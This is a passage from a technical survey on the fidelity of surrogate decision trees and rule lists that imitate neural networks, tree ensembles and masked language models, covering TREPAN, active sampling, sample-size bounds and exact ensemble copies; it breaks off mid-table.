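The heart and protein-coding trees have about the same overall fidelity, but the heart trees reproduce nine in ten of their networks' errors, while the protein-coding trees reproduce fewer than six in ten. The protein-coding networks are wrong on only 5.9% of examples, so the errors their trees fail to reproduce lower fidelity by less than 2.5 percentage points.

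The promoter trees are the least useful for finding the networks' mistakes. The networks misclassified about 44 of the 468 sequences. The trees repeated about 18 of those errors and classified the other 26 sequences correctly, so a biologist relying on them to find the networks' errors would miss more than half.

The trees also make mistakes that the networks don't. The promoter trees misclassified about 58 sequences, and the networks classified about 40 of those correctly. Anyone who blamed the network for a promoter tree's mistake would therefore be wrong about 70% of the time. The figure is 60% for protein coding, 30% for voting and 24% for heart disease.

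The promoter trees' fidelity of 85.7% is also only about five points above the baseline agreement, and the trees agree with the true labels more often than with the networks. "Close approximation" fairly describes the heart and voting trees but overstates how well the promoter trees match their networks. The promoter trees did learn something from the networks, since they repeated 40% of the networks' mistakes, compared with the 12% expected if their errors were independent. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from imitation, because some sequences may be hard for any model.

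These percentages are based on few errors, except in protein coding. The 40% for promoters has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the heart and voting figures are too uncertain to rank. But the 50-point gap between heart and promoters is far larger than chance would explain.

### Four tasks and no trend

From the least to the most accurate network, the fidelities are 94.1, 85.7, 95.9 and 92.4%. Neither this sequence nor a smoother one would show how fidelity relates to accuracy, because the tasks and networks differ in other ways. The tasks have different numbers of features and examples, and presumably differently shaped decision boundaries. The networks also differ in size. Craven's thesis, which gives the same accuracies for these four tasks, reports that the networks averaged 267 parameters for heart disease and 2,641 for protein coding. Any of these differences could raise or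 lower fidelity, and four data points are too few to separate their effects.

The thesis adds two tasks with more than two classes, and one of them shows that trees can be about equally faithful to networks that differ widely in accuracy. To diagnose faults in telephone lines, Craven extracted trees with a fidelity of 89.3% from ensembles of twenty networks that were right only 65.3% of the time. The trees for the promoter networks, which were right 90.6% of the time, had a fidelity of 89.1%.

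That promoter figure is 3.4 points higher than in 1995, although the networks were no more accurate. Craven had changed TREPAN, which now required 10,000 inputs per node instead of 1,000, allowed up to 31 internal nodes, and had an improved search for m-of-n tests. Fidelity also rose for heart disease (to 96.0%), protein coding (to 94.1%) and voting (to 96.8%).

Applying the two-class formulas again shows where the gains came from. For promoters, fidelity on errors rose from about 40% to 59%, but the trees' accuracy did not reflect this improvement, moving only from 87.6% to 87.4%. For protein coding, fidelity on errors stayed at 58%, so the whole gain was on cases that the networks classified correctly. The new promoter trees were also much harder to read, with an average of 105.5 conditions in their tests instead of 23.8.

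### Trees without generated inputs

Craven also ran TREPAN on the relabelled training examples alone, without generated inputs. Fidelity on test cases fell for heart disease and promoters, and often got worse as the trees grew. With only a few hundred training examples, the larger trees were overfitting. For protein coding, the generated inputs made little difference, probably because the training sets were already very large.

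In the telephone task, TREPAN did considerably better without the extra queries. Many of the features depend on one another, but TREPAN draws each one almost independently, so it trained its trees on combinations that real telephone lines seldom produce. Drawing inputs uniformly from all possible values was even worse. Extra queries therefore help only if their inputs resemble the cases on which the surrogate must match the model.

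### Disagreements near the boundary

A tree can also fail because the network's boundary is too intricate for it to reproduce. Craven tried TREPAN on a network that other researchers had trained to forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The network predicted the size of the next day's change, and the tree only had to classify that prediction as up or down. A tree with a single test reached a fidelity of nearly 80%, and growing it to 31 internal nodes hardly raised it.

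Craven's explanation is that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so its output crossed the line between "up" and "down" in many places. The tree could not follow all these crossings, but it captured the regions where the network predicted large changes. Simulated trading on the tree's predictions produced a profit curve very close to the network's. This is only indirect evidence, since two sets of forecasts can earn similar profits for different reasons.

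More direct evidence comes from a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. In each situation, the network estimated the value of stopping at the next floor and of carrying on, then chose the action with the higher estimate. A tree with four internal nodes made the same choice in 89.4% of situations during downward traffic, and in about 91 to 92% under two other traffic patterns. Craven plotted the network's two estimates for a sample of the disagreements, and in most cases they were nearly equal. The tree almost always matched the network when one estimate was clearly higher.

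The missing 10% of fidelity is therefore mostly harmless for someone who wants the gist of the lift controller. It matters more to anyone checking borderline decisions, such as the bank's risk officers when an applicant is only just refused. Craven suggests adding a third class, "either", for cases in which the network has no strong preference, so that readers of the tree can see where those cases are.

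### Extracted trees against directly trained ones

TREPAN's trees were also good classifiers. Craven and Shavlik compared them with trees that C4.5 and ID2-of-3 grew from the true labels. C4.5 is a standard program that uses one feature per test, and ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests, as TREPAN does.

| Task | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
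|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN did best on all four tasks, and every difference except those for promoters was statistically significant. Its m-of-n tests can't fully explain this, because ID2-of-3 uses them too. Node counts make TREPAN's trees look somewhat simpler than they are, since one m-of-n test can contain many conditions. TREPAN's protein-coding trees had 36 conditions and C4.5's had 155, but TREPAN's heart trees had slightly more conditions than C4.5's.

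Each network outperformed the tree extracted from it, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. Bewley, following Zhou, however, cites Craven and Shavlik among researchers whose extracted rules generalized better than the original networks.

A tree's advantage over C4.5 is also weak evidence of its fidelity. Craven and Shavlik did not report how often the directly trained trees agreed with the networks, but the accuracies set an upper limit. For heart disease, the better of the two programs could have agreed with the network on at most 90.1% of patients, so TREPAN's 94.1% is a gain from imitating the network. For promoters, the limit is 93.8%, high enough that a C4.5 tree trained without the network's answers might have matched the network better than TREPAN's tree did.

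A tree can learn more about heart disease from a network's predictions than from the actual diagnoses. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) gives the usual explanation, that a properly trained model has smoothed out irregularities in the data. Suppose one patient is ill although nothing in his record suggests it. A tree grown from the diagnoses may add a branch just to fit him. A network that has learned only the broad pattern will classify him as healthy, so a tree grown from its predictions needs no separate branch for him.

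However, TREPAN had a second advantage because it could label any number of new inputs, while C4.5 had only the original examples. Craven and Shavlik's comparison can't separate the two effects. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, came closer to testing smoothing on its own. They used CART, another standard tree-grower, to grow one tree from the true labels and another from a more complex model's predictions, with no generated inputs. They did this for 27 datasets, with 50 random divisions of each and six kinds of model.

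Relabelling usually didn't help. The tree grown from predictions was more accurate in a majority of comparisons on only 6 of the 27 datasets, or 7 when Löfström and Johansson recoded all the features as yes-or-no variables. When they counted only the model that did best on validation data in each division, the numbers rose to 10 with the original features and 11 with the recoded ones, which they take as a sign that more accurate models yield better trees. That may be true, but one of the six models was itself a CART tree, so a second CART tree grown from its predictions had little to gain, and ties counted against extraction. Dropping such comparisons would raise the numbers however accurate the other models were.

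Smoothing therefore seems to help on some datasets but not in general. Craven's choice of tasks probably explains part of the contrast, since he says he selected them because networks did better on them than directly trained trees. Even so, on one of his two additional tasks, predicting the stress of English words, an improved ID2-of-3 outperformed TREPAN by 85.3% to 83.9%, which Craven attributes largely to TREPAN's size limit.

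Löfström and Johansson also tried to predict from simple properties of a dataset whether extraction would help. With recoded features and all six models, their predictions were correct for 25 of the 27 datasets, whereas always answering "no" would have been correct for 20. Extraction tended to help when there were many examples per class and few examples per feature. With the original features, the same method was correct for 19 datasets, two fewer than always answering "no", so the rule is at best tentative. Löfström and Johansson expect a program designed for extraction to help on more datasets than CART did.

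## Overfitting and active sampling in decision-tree surrogates

Without generated inputs, a surrogate tree is prone to overfitting because its deeper splits are based on little data. Suppose an analyst labels 400 loan applications with the predictions of the bank's ensemble and grows a tree of depth six. The first split uses all 400 applications. If every split divides its applications evenly, each split on the next level uses 200, then 100, 50, 25, and only 12 or 13 on the last level, which has 32 of a full tree's 63 splits.

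The first few splits separate broad groups of applicants. The later ones fit the complicated parts of the decision boundary, such as an exception for self-employed people with small debts, but the tree has the least data there.

Suppose a tree of depth six can reproduce the ensemble's decisions exactly, and CART picks the right feature for every split. It must still place each threshold between two neighbouring applicants in the sample, and the ensemble's threshold could be anywhere in that gap. If applicants are evenly spread and CART uses the middle of the gap, it sends about one in $2n$ of a node's future applicants the wrong way, where $n$ is the number of examples at the node. That is 0.1% at the first split but 4% on the last level. Over all six levels, nearly 8% of new applicants are sent the wrong way at some split, although the tree matches the ensemble on all 400 training applications.

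CART may also pick the wrong feature. At a node with six refusals and six approvals, a numerical feature unrelated to the decision has a 2 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly. With 384 such features, the chance that at least one does so is 56%. The diabetes data in Bastani and colleagues' study have 384 features, though yes-or-no diagnoses are less likely to produce such a coincidence. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) consider a tree grown without a size limit to be largely an artefact of the method that grew it.

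### Sampling inside each leaf

More queries help only if they reach the thin parts of the tree. If one applicant in 500 belongs in a certain leaf, 1,000 new applicants drawn at random add two examples there, and it would take 500,000 to add 1,000. The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, like TREPAN, generates inputs within the leaf's own region instead. It works as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the training inputs. This describes the applicants as several overlapping groups, in each of which every feature follows its own bell curve.
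2. Start with a single leaf that gives the explained model's most common answer.
3. For each leaf, draw $n$ new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to it, and query the model for their labels.
4. Find the feature and threshold that best separate those labels.
5. Split the leaf where the gain is highest. Repeat until the tree has the chosen size or no split gains anything.

The mixture preserves some relationships between features that TREPAN loses. Features are independent within each group, but if one group is young with low incomes and another is older with high incomes, age and income rise together across the whole sample.

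Step 3 takes little computation because each test compares one feature with one threshold, so the path to a leaf only sets lower and upper limits on some features. The algorithm calculates what share of each group falls within the limits and reweights the groups accordingly. For example, if two groups are equally large, and 5% of one and 50% of the other earn more than $60,000, their weights in a leaf for incomes above $60,000 become 9% and 91%. The algorithm then picks a group with those probabilities and draws each feature from the permitted part of that group's bell curve for it, so every draw lands in the leaf. The older born-again method of Breiman and Shang draws from the whole distribution and discards whatever falls outside the leaf, which leaves it with few new examples at the deeper levels.

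The gain in step 4 is the reduction in Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the answers are at a node:

$$H=w\left(1-\sum_y p_y^2\right)$$

Here $w$ is the share of all inputs that reach the node, and $p_y$ is the share of those inputs for which the model answers $y$. If a leaf receives 40% of applicants and the ensemble refuses half of them, $H$ is 0.20. A test on debts might divide this leaf into equal halves, with refusal rates of 90% and 10%. Each half then has an $H$ of 0.036, so the gain is 0.128. A leaf that receives 2% of applicants can gain at most 0.01, so the algorithm leaves it until later and may never split it if the tree is small.

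### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Bastani and colleagues compare their tree with the exact greedy tree, which the same procedure would build if it had unlimited examples at every node. They prove that, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, with enough samples per node the two trees agree on at least $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof works down from the root. If nearly the same inputs reach a node in both trees, the estimated gain of each possible split is close to its true gain. The threshold chosen from these estimates is then close to the ideal one, so nearly the same inputs reach the next level. The proof requires a single best split at each node, because the two trees could choose different splits if there were a tie. It also requires the inputs to have a bounded range, which the analyst can ensure by cutting off the tails of the bell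 curves.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that either tree resembles the explained model. Suppose the ensemble approves applicants whose income and requested loan are both high or both low, and refuses the rest, with a quarter of applicants in each combination. Splitting on either income or loan alone leaves half the applicants on each side refused, wherever the threshold is. Every gain is zero, so the algorithm stops at a single leaf with a fidelity of 50%, although a tree with three tests would copy the ensemble perfectly. The theorem's assumptions exclude this exact case because the gains are tied, but it shows how a method that looks only one split ahead can fail however much data it has.

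The theorem also doesn't specify how many samples are enough. One inequality in the proof limits the error in an estimated probability to $4\ln n/\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large. At 1,000 samples, the number Bastani and colleagues used for diabetes, that limit would be 0.87, close to the maximum possible error of 1. The estimates may be far more accurate in practice, but only experiments can establish that.

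Some underfitting comes from the type of split. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, argue that CART and C4.5 cannot produce trees that are both small and accurate enough to mimic a neural network, except on very small problems. Their trees test a weighted sum of many features at each node, which allows slanting boundaries. They fitted a 39-node tree to the internal features of a network that sorts images into 16 classes. The tree had an error rate of 0% on the training images and 7.9% on the test images, compared with the network's 0.2% and 6.8%. These errors are measured against the true labels, but they imply that the tree's fidelity to the network is 99.8% on the training images and between 85.3% and 98.9% on the test images. However, the tree is less readable than one with single-feature splits, and it uses 1,366 features in all.

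*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports a similar weakness in local surrogates. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the explained network had more than two or three layers, while trees with soft, gradual splits remained more faithful. LIME generates its own sample around each case, so a shortage of examples is probably not the main reason.

### Fidelity on held-out data

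Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees as explanations of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and a neural network on each of five datasets. In the table, the classification scores are F1 (higher is better), and the scores for car fuel consumption and student grades are mean squared errors (MSE, lower is better).

| Dataset and explained model | Model's score against the truth | Fidelity, active sampling | Fidelity, CART |
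|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer, network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology, forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology, network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer, forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Fuel consumption, forest (MSE) | 8.62 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Fuel consumption, network (MSE) | 13.77 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
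| Student grades, forest (MSE) | 4.47 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades, network (MSE) | 6.60 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Active sampling did better in all ten rows and on two control tasks. On one of these tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill, its trees matched the controller's action 81.3% of the time, compared with 78.6% for CART.

The largest gain in F1 was for the prostate cancer forest, from 0.818 to 0.900. This dataset has only 97 patients, so CART should be shortest of examples here. But the gain was only 0.022 for the neural network trained on the same patients, so the number of patients can't be the whole explanation. The test sets are also tiny. If Bastani and colleagues held out 30% of the patients, as they did for diabetes, each test set had 29, and a difference of 0.082 would amount to roughly two patients. They report medians over 20 random divisions of the data, which makes a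 fluke less likely, but their table doesn't include a measure of spread. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

### Did the trees imitate the more accurate model better?

The forest was more accurate than the neural network on all five datasets. With active sampling, the trees also had higher fidelity to the forest than to the network on prostate cancer and both regression tasks, though only slightly higher for fuel consumption. The two fidelities were almost equal on breast cancer. On dermatology, fidelity was lower for the forest (0.970) than for the network (0.997).

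This looks like weak support for the idea that accurate models are easier to imitate, but the forest and the network also differ in the shape of their decision boundaries. A forest consists of decision trees, so its boundary is made of the same kind of flat pieces as the surrogate's, while a network's boundary can slant and curve. Since the forest was always the more accurate model, the table can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of this similarity in shape.

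The pattern is even weaker for CART, which imitated the forest and the network about equally well on all three classification tasks, with differences of at most 0.004. The advantage on prostate cancer and the disadvantage on dermatology both appeared only with active sampling. Any explanation based on the models' accuracy would have to account for why neither appeared with CART.

Student grades is the only dataset with a large difference under both methods, but squared error may exaggerate that difference because, unlike R², it doesn't adjust for how much the explained model's predictions vary. If the forest's predictions stayed close to the average grade while the network's varied widely, a tree would have a smaller squared error for the forest even if it captured the same share of the variation in both.

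### The diabetes forest

Bastani and colleagues trained the diabetes forest, their main example, on 404 patients and tested it on 174. Its F1 score was 0.24, barely better than the roughly 0.21 that flagging every patient as high-risk would have given.

Even so, trees built with active sampling imitated this forest better than CART and born-again trees did at every tree size. Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could trust what they read in a tree. They used a 31-node tree to answer four questions, such as whether patients above a certain age are classified as high-risk, and then checked the answers by running the forest on generated patients. All four answers matched the forest's predictions, compared with three of four for a list of rules fitted to the same forest.

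One branch of the tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they also had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have told them how to reduce their risk. Patients without such a diagnosis might not have known they were at risk. If the hospital used the forest to decide whom to help, it would withdraw help from people who needed it.

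Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data. Ranking features by overall influence would not have revealed it, because none of the diagnoses in that branch was among the top 40. The tree therefore exposed a real fault in the forest, even though the forest's accuracy was poor.

### Different trees from the same forest

If two runs of an extraction method produce different trees, a reader may draw different conclusions about the same model. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs, counting the positions where both trees tested the same feature against the same threshold. They found that 52% of positions matched with 2,000 samples per node and 67% with 20,000. The corresponding figures for born-again trees were 22% and 25%. The comparison did not include CART.

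A third of the positions still differed with 20,000 samples per node. Near-ties between splits can cause this. Suppose two candidate splits give different answers on 10% of inputs, and one agrees with the forest one percentage point more often overall. Telling which is better with 95% confidence takes about 3,800 samples. If the difference is a tenth of a point, it takes about 380,000.

*Approximation Trees* (2018) describes a method that tests for such near-ties. It keeps generating inputs at a node until one split is significantly better than the others or the sample reaches a cap. When its developers extracted 100 trees from the same forest, raising the cap from 10,000 towards 1,000,000 samples per node made the trees' structure much more stable. They also say that larger trees gain a little by "overfitting" the forest, but this seems to mean copying the forest's own peculiarities, as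 a faithful surrogate should.

Trees with different structures can also make the same decisions, so Jacobs and colleagues measure stability by how often the trees' decisions agree. They ran their extraction method, Trustee, 50 times on a forest that detects network attacks. The extracted trees mostly agreed, but a few had a mean agreement of only about 80% with the rest. This measure is more relevant than matching nodes for someone who needs correct predictions of the model's behaviour, but it may falsely reassure someone who reads the top of the tree to learn which features matter.

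### How many examples are enough

Checking a surrogate on every possible input is rarely feasible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that even deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a given tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Analysts therefore must infer fidelity from a sample.

The classical bound in the first section applies only to a tree that matches the explained model on every training input. A more general one follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every tree the program could have produced satisfies

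$$\left|\text{training fidelity}-\text{true fidelity}\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $|H|$ is the number of possible trees. Allow 100 possible tests at each of the 63 splits and two labels for each of the 64 leaves, and $\ln|H|$ is about 334. For the tree grown from 400 applications, the right-hand side is then 0.65 at 95% confidence. A training fidelity of 95% would guarantee a true fidelity of only 30%. To reduce the possible gap to five percentage points, the analyst would need about 67,600 examples. A depth-three tree would need about 8,300, ten times as many as for a tree that matches its sample perfectly.

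These numbers are so large because the bound must hold for every possible tree at once. The analyst needs only about 740 held-out queries to check one finished tree to within five percentage points at the same confidence. The training bound is useful mainly for explaining why big trees require so much data.

Both calculations also assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Sampling leaf by leaf breaks this assumption for the training examples, so the bound doesn't apply to Bastani and colleagues' method. Ozaki and colleagues mention the same obstacle and leave sampling within leaves for future work.

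### Guaranteed trees for language models

Ozaki and colleagues applied this kind of theory to four language models that predict missing words, two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa. Each sentence described a person by period of birth, place and occupation, and the model filled in "she" or "he". They then trained a decision tree to imitate the model's choices.

Their bound allows the tree to miss up to $k$ of the $m$ training examples:

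$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|(k+1)\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta}+k\right]+k$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and $\delta$ to 0.1, which means 90% confidence that fidelity is at least 80%. A tree with three internal nodes and no misses then needs 124 examples, and one with 18 internal nodes and up to 15 misses needs 546.

Parts of this calculation are too optimistic. With $k=0$ the formula should reduce to the classical bound, but it gives a slightly lower value because one step of the proof treats $\varepsilon^0$ as no larger than $\varepsilon$. The count of possible trees has a larger effect. Ozaki and colleagues use $n^{22}$ for trees with $n$ internal nodes and 22 features, which leads to 321 examples for 18 nodes and no misses. Counting every combination of tree shape, tests and leaf labels raises this to about 450, although many of those trees give identical answers.

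Combining five periods, nine places and eight occupations gives only 360 possible sentences. Several of the required samples are larger than that, so querying every sentence once would have taken fewer queries and given the exact fidelity. Because there are so few sentences, Ozaki and colleagues could check their trees against all 360. The table gives the results for trees with up to ten internal nodes, grown from 409 random draws.

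| Language model | Disagreement on training examples | Disagreement on all 360 sentences | Estimated disagreement on unseen sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 5.6% | 13% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 2.7% | 6% |
| BERT-base | 2.2% | 4.0% | 8% |
| BERT-large | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2% |

All four trees have a fidelity far above the guaranteed 80%, but they have overfitted. The last column is an estimate that assumes uniform draws. In that case, 409 draws would repeat many sentences and miss about 115 of the 360. The disagreements that the training examples can't account for must be among those 115. By this estimate, the tree for RoBERTa-base had a fidelity of only about 87% on sentences it had never seen.

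The experiment cannot measure how fidelity depends on accuracy, because these sentences have no correct pronoun. Ozaki and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa models were harder to imitate because they were trained on more text and might be more complex. But within each family the large version was easier to imitate than the base version, so size alone did not make a model harder to imitate.

In the experiment, querying RoBERTa-base to label 409 sentences took nearly 11 minutes on a laptop, while growing the tree took less than a millisecond. At that rate, labelling the 67,600 examples for a depth-six tree would take about 30 hours.

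### Generated inputs and real ones

Craven's telephone trees lost fidelity because their generated inputs were unlike real lines. The more the generated and real distributions differ, the larger such a loss can be. If no kind of applicant is more than five times as common in reality as in the generated sample, the share of disagreements on real applicants is at most five times the share on generated ones. A fidelity of 98% on generated inputs would then guarantee at least 90% on real ones. But if the generator hardly ever produces some common kind of applicant, high fidelity on generated inputs doesn't guarantee fidelity on that kind. Bastani and colleagues prove their convergence theorem for the fitted mixture, and they list more expressive input distributions as future work.

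*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) reports a test of how local surrogates handle a change in distribution. Each surrogate was fitted to one of two kinds of generated data and tested on the other. One kind came from CTGAN, a neural network that learns to produce realistic table rows, and the other from LIME's cruder random sampling. The linear surrogate fitted to LIME's data handled the change better than the tree fitted to CTGAN's data. The paper attributes this to noise in LIME's data. Another possible explanation is that the tree, being more flexible, had fitted its own sample more closely.

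Real test inputs also leave some of a tree's paths untested. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) extracts TREPAN trees with fidelities above 90% and compares how many of a tree's paths different test sets reach. Generated inputs covered about 51% more paths than the same number of ordinary test inputs. High fidelity on real test data is therefore no evidence of fidelity on paths that no test input followed.

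Trustee reuses the available data instead of generating new inputs. In each of 50 rounds, it draws a random 30% of the data, grows a CART tree on part of the draw and tests it on the rest. It then adds the inputs on which the tree and the model disagreed back to the data, so that they have more weight in later trees. Trustee keeps the most faithful of the 50 trees, prunes it to the branches that handle the most inputs, and repeats the whole procedure ten times. It returns the one of the ten resulting trees that agrees best with the others.

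This reweighting cut the number of nodes by about 20% and raised fidelity by 2 to 3% in the large tree for the attack-detecting forest, but it made no difference to two smaller trees. The pruning matters more to readers, since the unpruned tree for that forest had 899 nodes. However, reweighting adds no new kinds of input, and copies of the same input may end up in both the training and test sets of a later round, which would make the tree look more faithful than it is.

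Jacobs and colleagues examined a neural network that distinguishes traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other internet traffic. A decision tree with three splits reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test data. Each split tested a single byte near the start of the recording. Most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the others had, so those bytes held different kinds of information in the two classes, which made the classes easy to tell apart.

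Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble other traffic. According to the tree, the network should have misclassified all of them, but its F1 remained at 0.955. It fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree correctly showed that the network relied on superficial clues, but the network used many more than the tree's three. These clues always occurred together in the ordinary test data, which therefore could not reveal the difference. Jacobs and colleagues found it by varying the bytes independently, which produced inputs quite unlike any in the original data.

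## Exact tree copies of tree ensembles and their size

The three-split tree matched the VPN detector on every test recording but left out most of the clues the network used. An analyst can rule out such omissions when the model is a tree ensemble. An ensemble divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, so an algorithm can in principle account for all of them and produce a single tree that gives the ensemble's answer on every possible input, including inputs nobody has recorded.

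An exact tree copy makes the same prediction as the ensemble for every input, so its fidelity is 1 on any sample and it can't overfit to one. It is therefore exactly as accurate as the ensemble and makes the same errors. A more complicated decision boundary makes the tree larger but doesn't reduce its fidelity.

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), Vidal and Schiffer look for the smallest decision tree that exactly reproduces a tree ensemble. Breiman and Shang's older method, which has almost the same name, only approximates the ensemble from generated samples.

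### A copy worked out by hand

Suppose the bank has an ensemble of three trees that vote on each applicant, using only income and debts (in thousands of dollars). The first tree approves anyone who earns more than 30 and owes at most 20. The second approves anyone who owes at most 10 or earns more than 50. The third approves anyone who earns more than 50. Together they have eight leaves.

The thresholds are 30 and 50 for income and 10 and 20 for debts, and they cut the space of applicants into nine cells. None of the trees can distinguish two applicants in the same cell, so the ensemble has one answer per cell. The number of votes for approval is in brackets:

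| | Income up to 30 | Income 30 to 50 | Income above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts up to 10 | refuse (1) | approve (2) | approve (3) |
| Debts 10 to 20 | refuse (0) | refuse (1) | approve (3) |
| Debts above 20 | refuse (0) | refuse (0) | approve (2) |

A tree that reproduces this table is an exact copy. To find the shallowest one, Vidal and Schiffer use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones. Here the smaller problems are boxes, meaning rectangular blocks of neighbouring cells. Write $\Phi(B)$ for the smallest depth of a tree that is correct everywhere in box $B$. If every cell in $B$ has the same answer, $\Phi(B)=0$. Otherwise

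$$\Phi(B)=1+\min_{\text{cuts}}\ \max\{\Phi(B_1),\Phi(B_2)\}$$

where each possible cut divides $B$ into two smaller boxes, $B_1$ and $B_2$.

The whole table has four possible first cuts. Cutting at debts of 10 separates the top row from the other two. The top row then needs one more cut, at an income of 30, and the other two rows need one at 50, which gives a tree of depth two with four leaves. Cutting first at an income of 50 settles the right-hand column, but the remaining six cells need two more levels, so the depth is three. The other two first cuts also lead to a depth of three, so the algorithm cuts at debts of 10. The final tree doesn't use the threshold at 20, because the other two trees in the ensemble outvote the first one wherever that threshold would matter.

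A greedy program, which looks only one split ahead, would start with income instead. If each cell holds the same share of applicants, the cut at 50 reduces Gini impurity the most. The greedy tree is also exact and has four leaves, but it is one level deeper. Trees with perfect fidelity to the same model can therefore differ in the order of their splits.

### Finding the smallest copy

The example has only 36 boxes. With ten features and ten thresholds on each, there are about $1.6\times10^{18}$ boxes, far too many to solve one by one. Vidal and Schiffer therefore use bounds to skip boxes that can't improve the result.

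Vidal and Schiffer also prove that finding an exact copy with the minimum depth or the fewest leaves is NP-hard, as is minimising one and breaking ties with the other. An analyst can't know in advance whether the algorithm will finish in a reasonable time, and adding features or thresholds can make it much slower. Vidal and Schiffer nevertheless report that it finds optimal trees for many datasets of practical interest.

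Building an exact copy is conceptually easy if it doesn't have to be small. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) describes a method that attaches the second tree to every leaf of the first, the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then labels each final leaf with the majority vote. For the bank's three trees this gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 leaves, although four would be enough. For 500 trees with eight leaves each, it could give $8^{500}$ leaves, a number with 452 digits. Most of the paths to those leaves would be contradictory (requiring an income both below 30 and above 50, for instance), but the tree would be too large to build first and prune afterwards.

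### How large the copy has to be

Even the smallest exact copy of an ensemble can be far larger than the ensemble. Suppose each of 23 trees tests a different yes-or-no feature, and the bank approves anyone with at least 12 favourable answers. The ensemble has 46 leaves. Every path in a single-tree copy must continue until it reaches 12 favourable or 12 unfavourable answers, and paths with the same count can't be merged, so the smallest copy has 2,704,156 leaves.

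*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves the more general result that, for some forests, every equivalent set of if-then rules is vastly larger than the forest. Those forests can't have small tree copies, because any decision tree converts into an equivalent set of rules of about the same size.

The blow-up comes partly from the tree format. TREPAN could express the 23-question ensemble as a single 12-of-23 test. A decision diagram, which is like a tree but lets branches merge, needs only 144 test nodes, one for each possible pair of counts of favourable and unfavourable answers so far. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives counting rules like this as a standard case where diagrams are compact and trees aren't.

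Gossen and Steffen (2019), in *Large Random Forests*, turned forests of 10,000 trees into exact decision diagrams. They added one tree at a time, kept a tally of votes at the end of each path, and replaced the tallies with the winning class after adding the last tree. During this process, a solver removed contradictory paths. Without that step, the method would hardly have worked for more than 100 trees.

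The final diagrams were far smaller than the forests. On congressional voting records, the size fell from 988,358 to 1,148, and on breast cancer data from 5,494,682 to 3,760. On a tiny contact lens dataset, the diagram's size was only 11. On real data, then, the number of trees can be a poor guide to the size of an exact copy. As Gossen and Steffen added trees, the average number of steps needed to classify an example levelled off, which makes sense if the later trees mostly repeat distinctions that earlier ones had already made. However, these are small, standard datasets, and unfolding a diagram into a tree enlarges it by duplicating every part that several paths share.

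Vidal and Schiffer describe their copies as typically simpler and more interpretable than the ensembles. *PACE* (2026), which presents a later method for compressing ensembles, warns that an exact single tree may still be very large in practice. Both can be true, because a tree can be much simpler than an ensemble and still be far too big for the bank's half page.

### Exact rules from neural networks

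*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) does the same for small neural networks, turning each into a list of if-then rules with identical predictions. The networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. While the same units stay active, the network is a linear formula. NN2Rules works forward through the layers, finding which feature values switch each unit on or off, and combines these conditions into rules for the final prediction. Features must be categorical, so Lal and Mithal first sorted numbers such as age into three bins.

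Lal and Mithal tested the method on four two-class tasks: whether a car is acceptable, whether a nursery school admits a child, whether a woman uses contraception, and whether a person earns more than $50,000. Every network had two hidden layers, of six and three units. The rules cover only the positive class, and any input that matches none of them counts as negative. They also tried a shorter list without the rules that matched no training example.

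| Dataset | Network accuracy | Possible inputs | Rules, exact list | Rules, short list | Fidelity, short list | Fidelity on errors, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 96.2% | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 54% |
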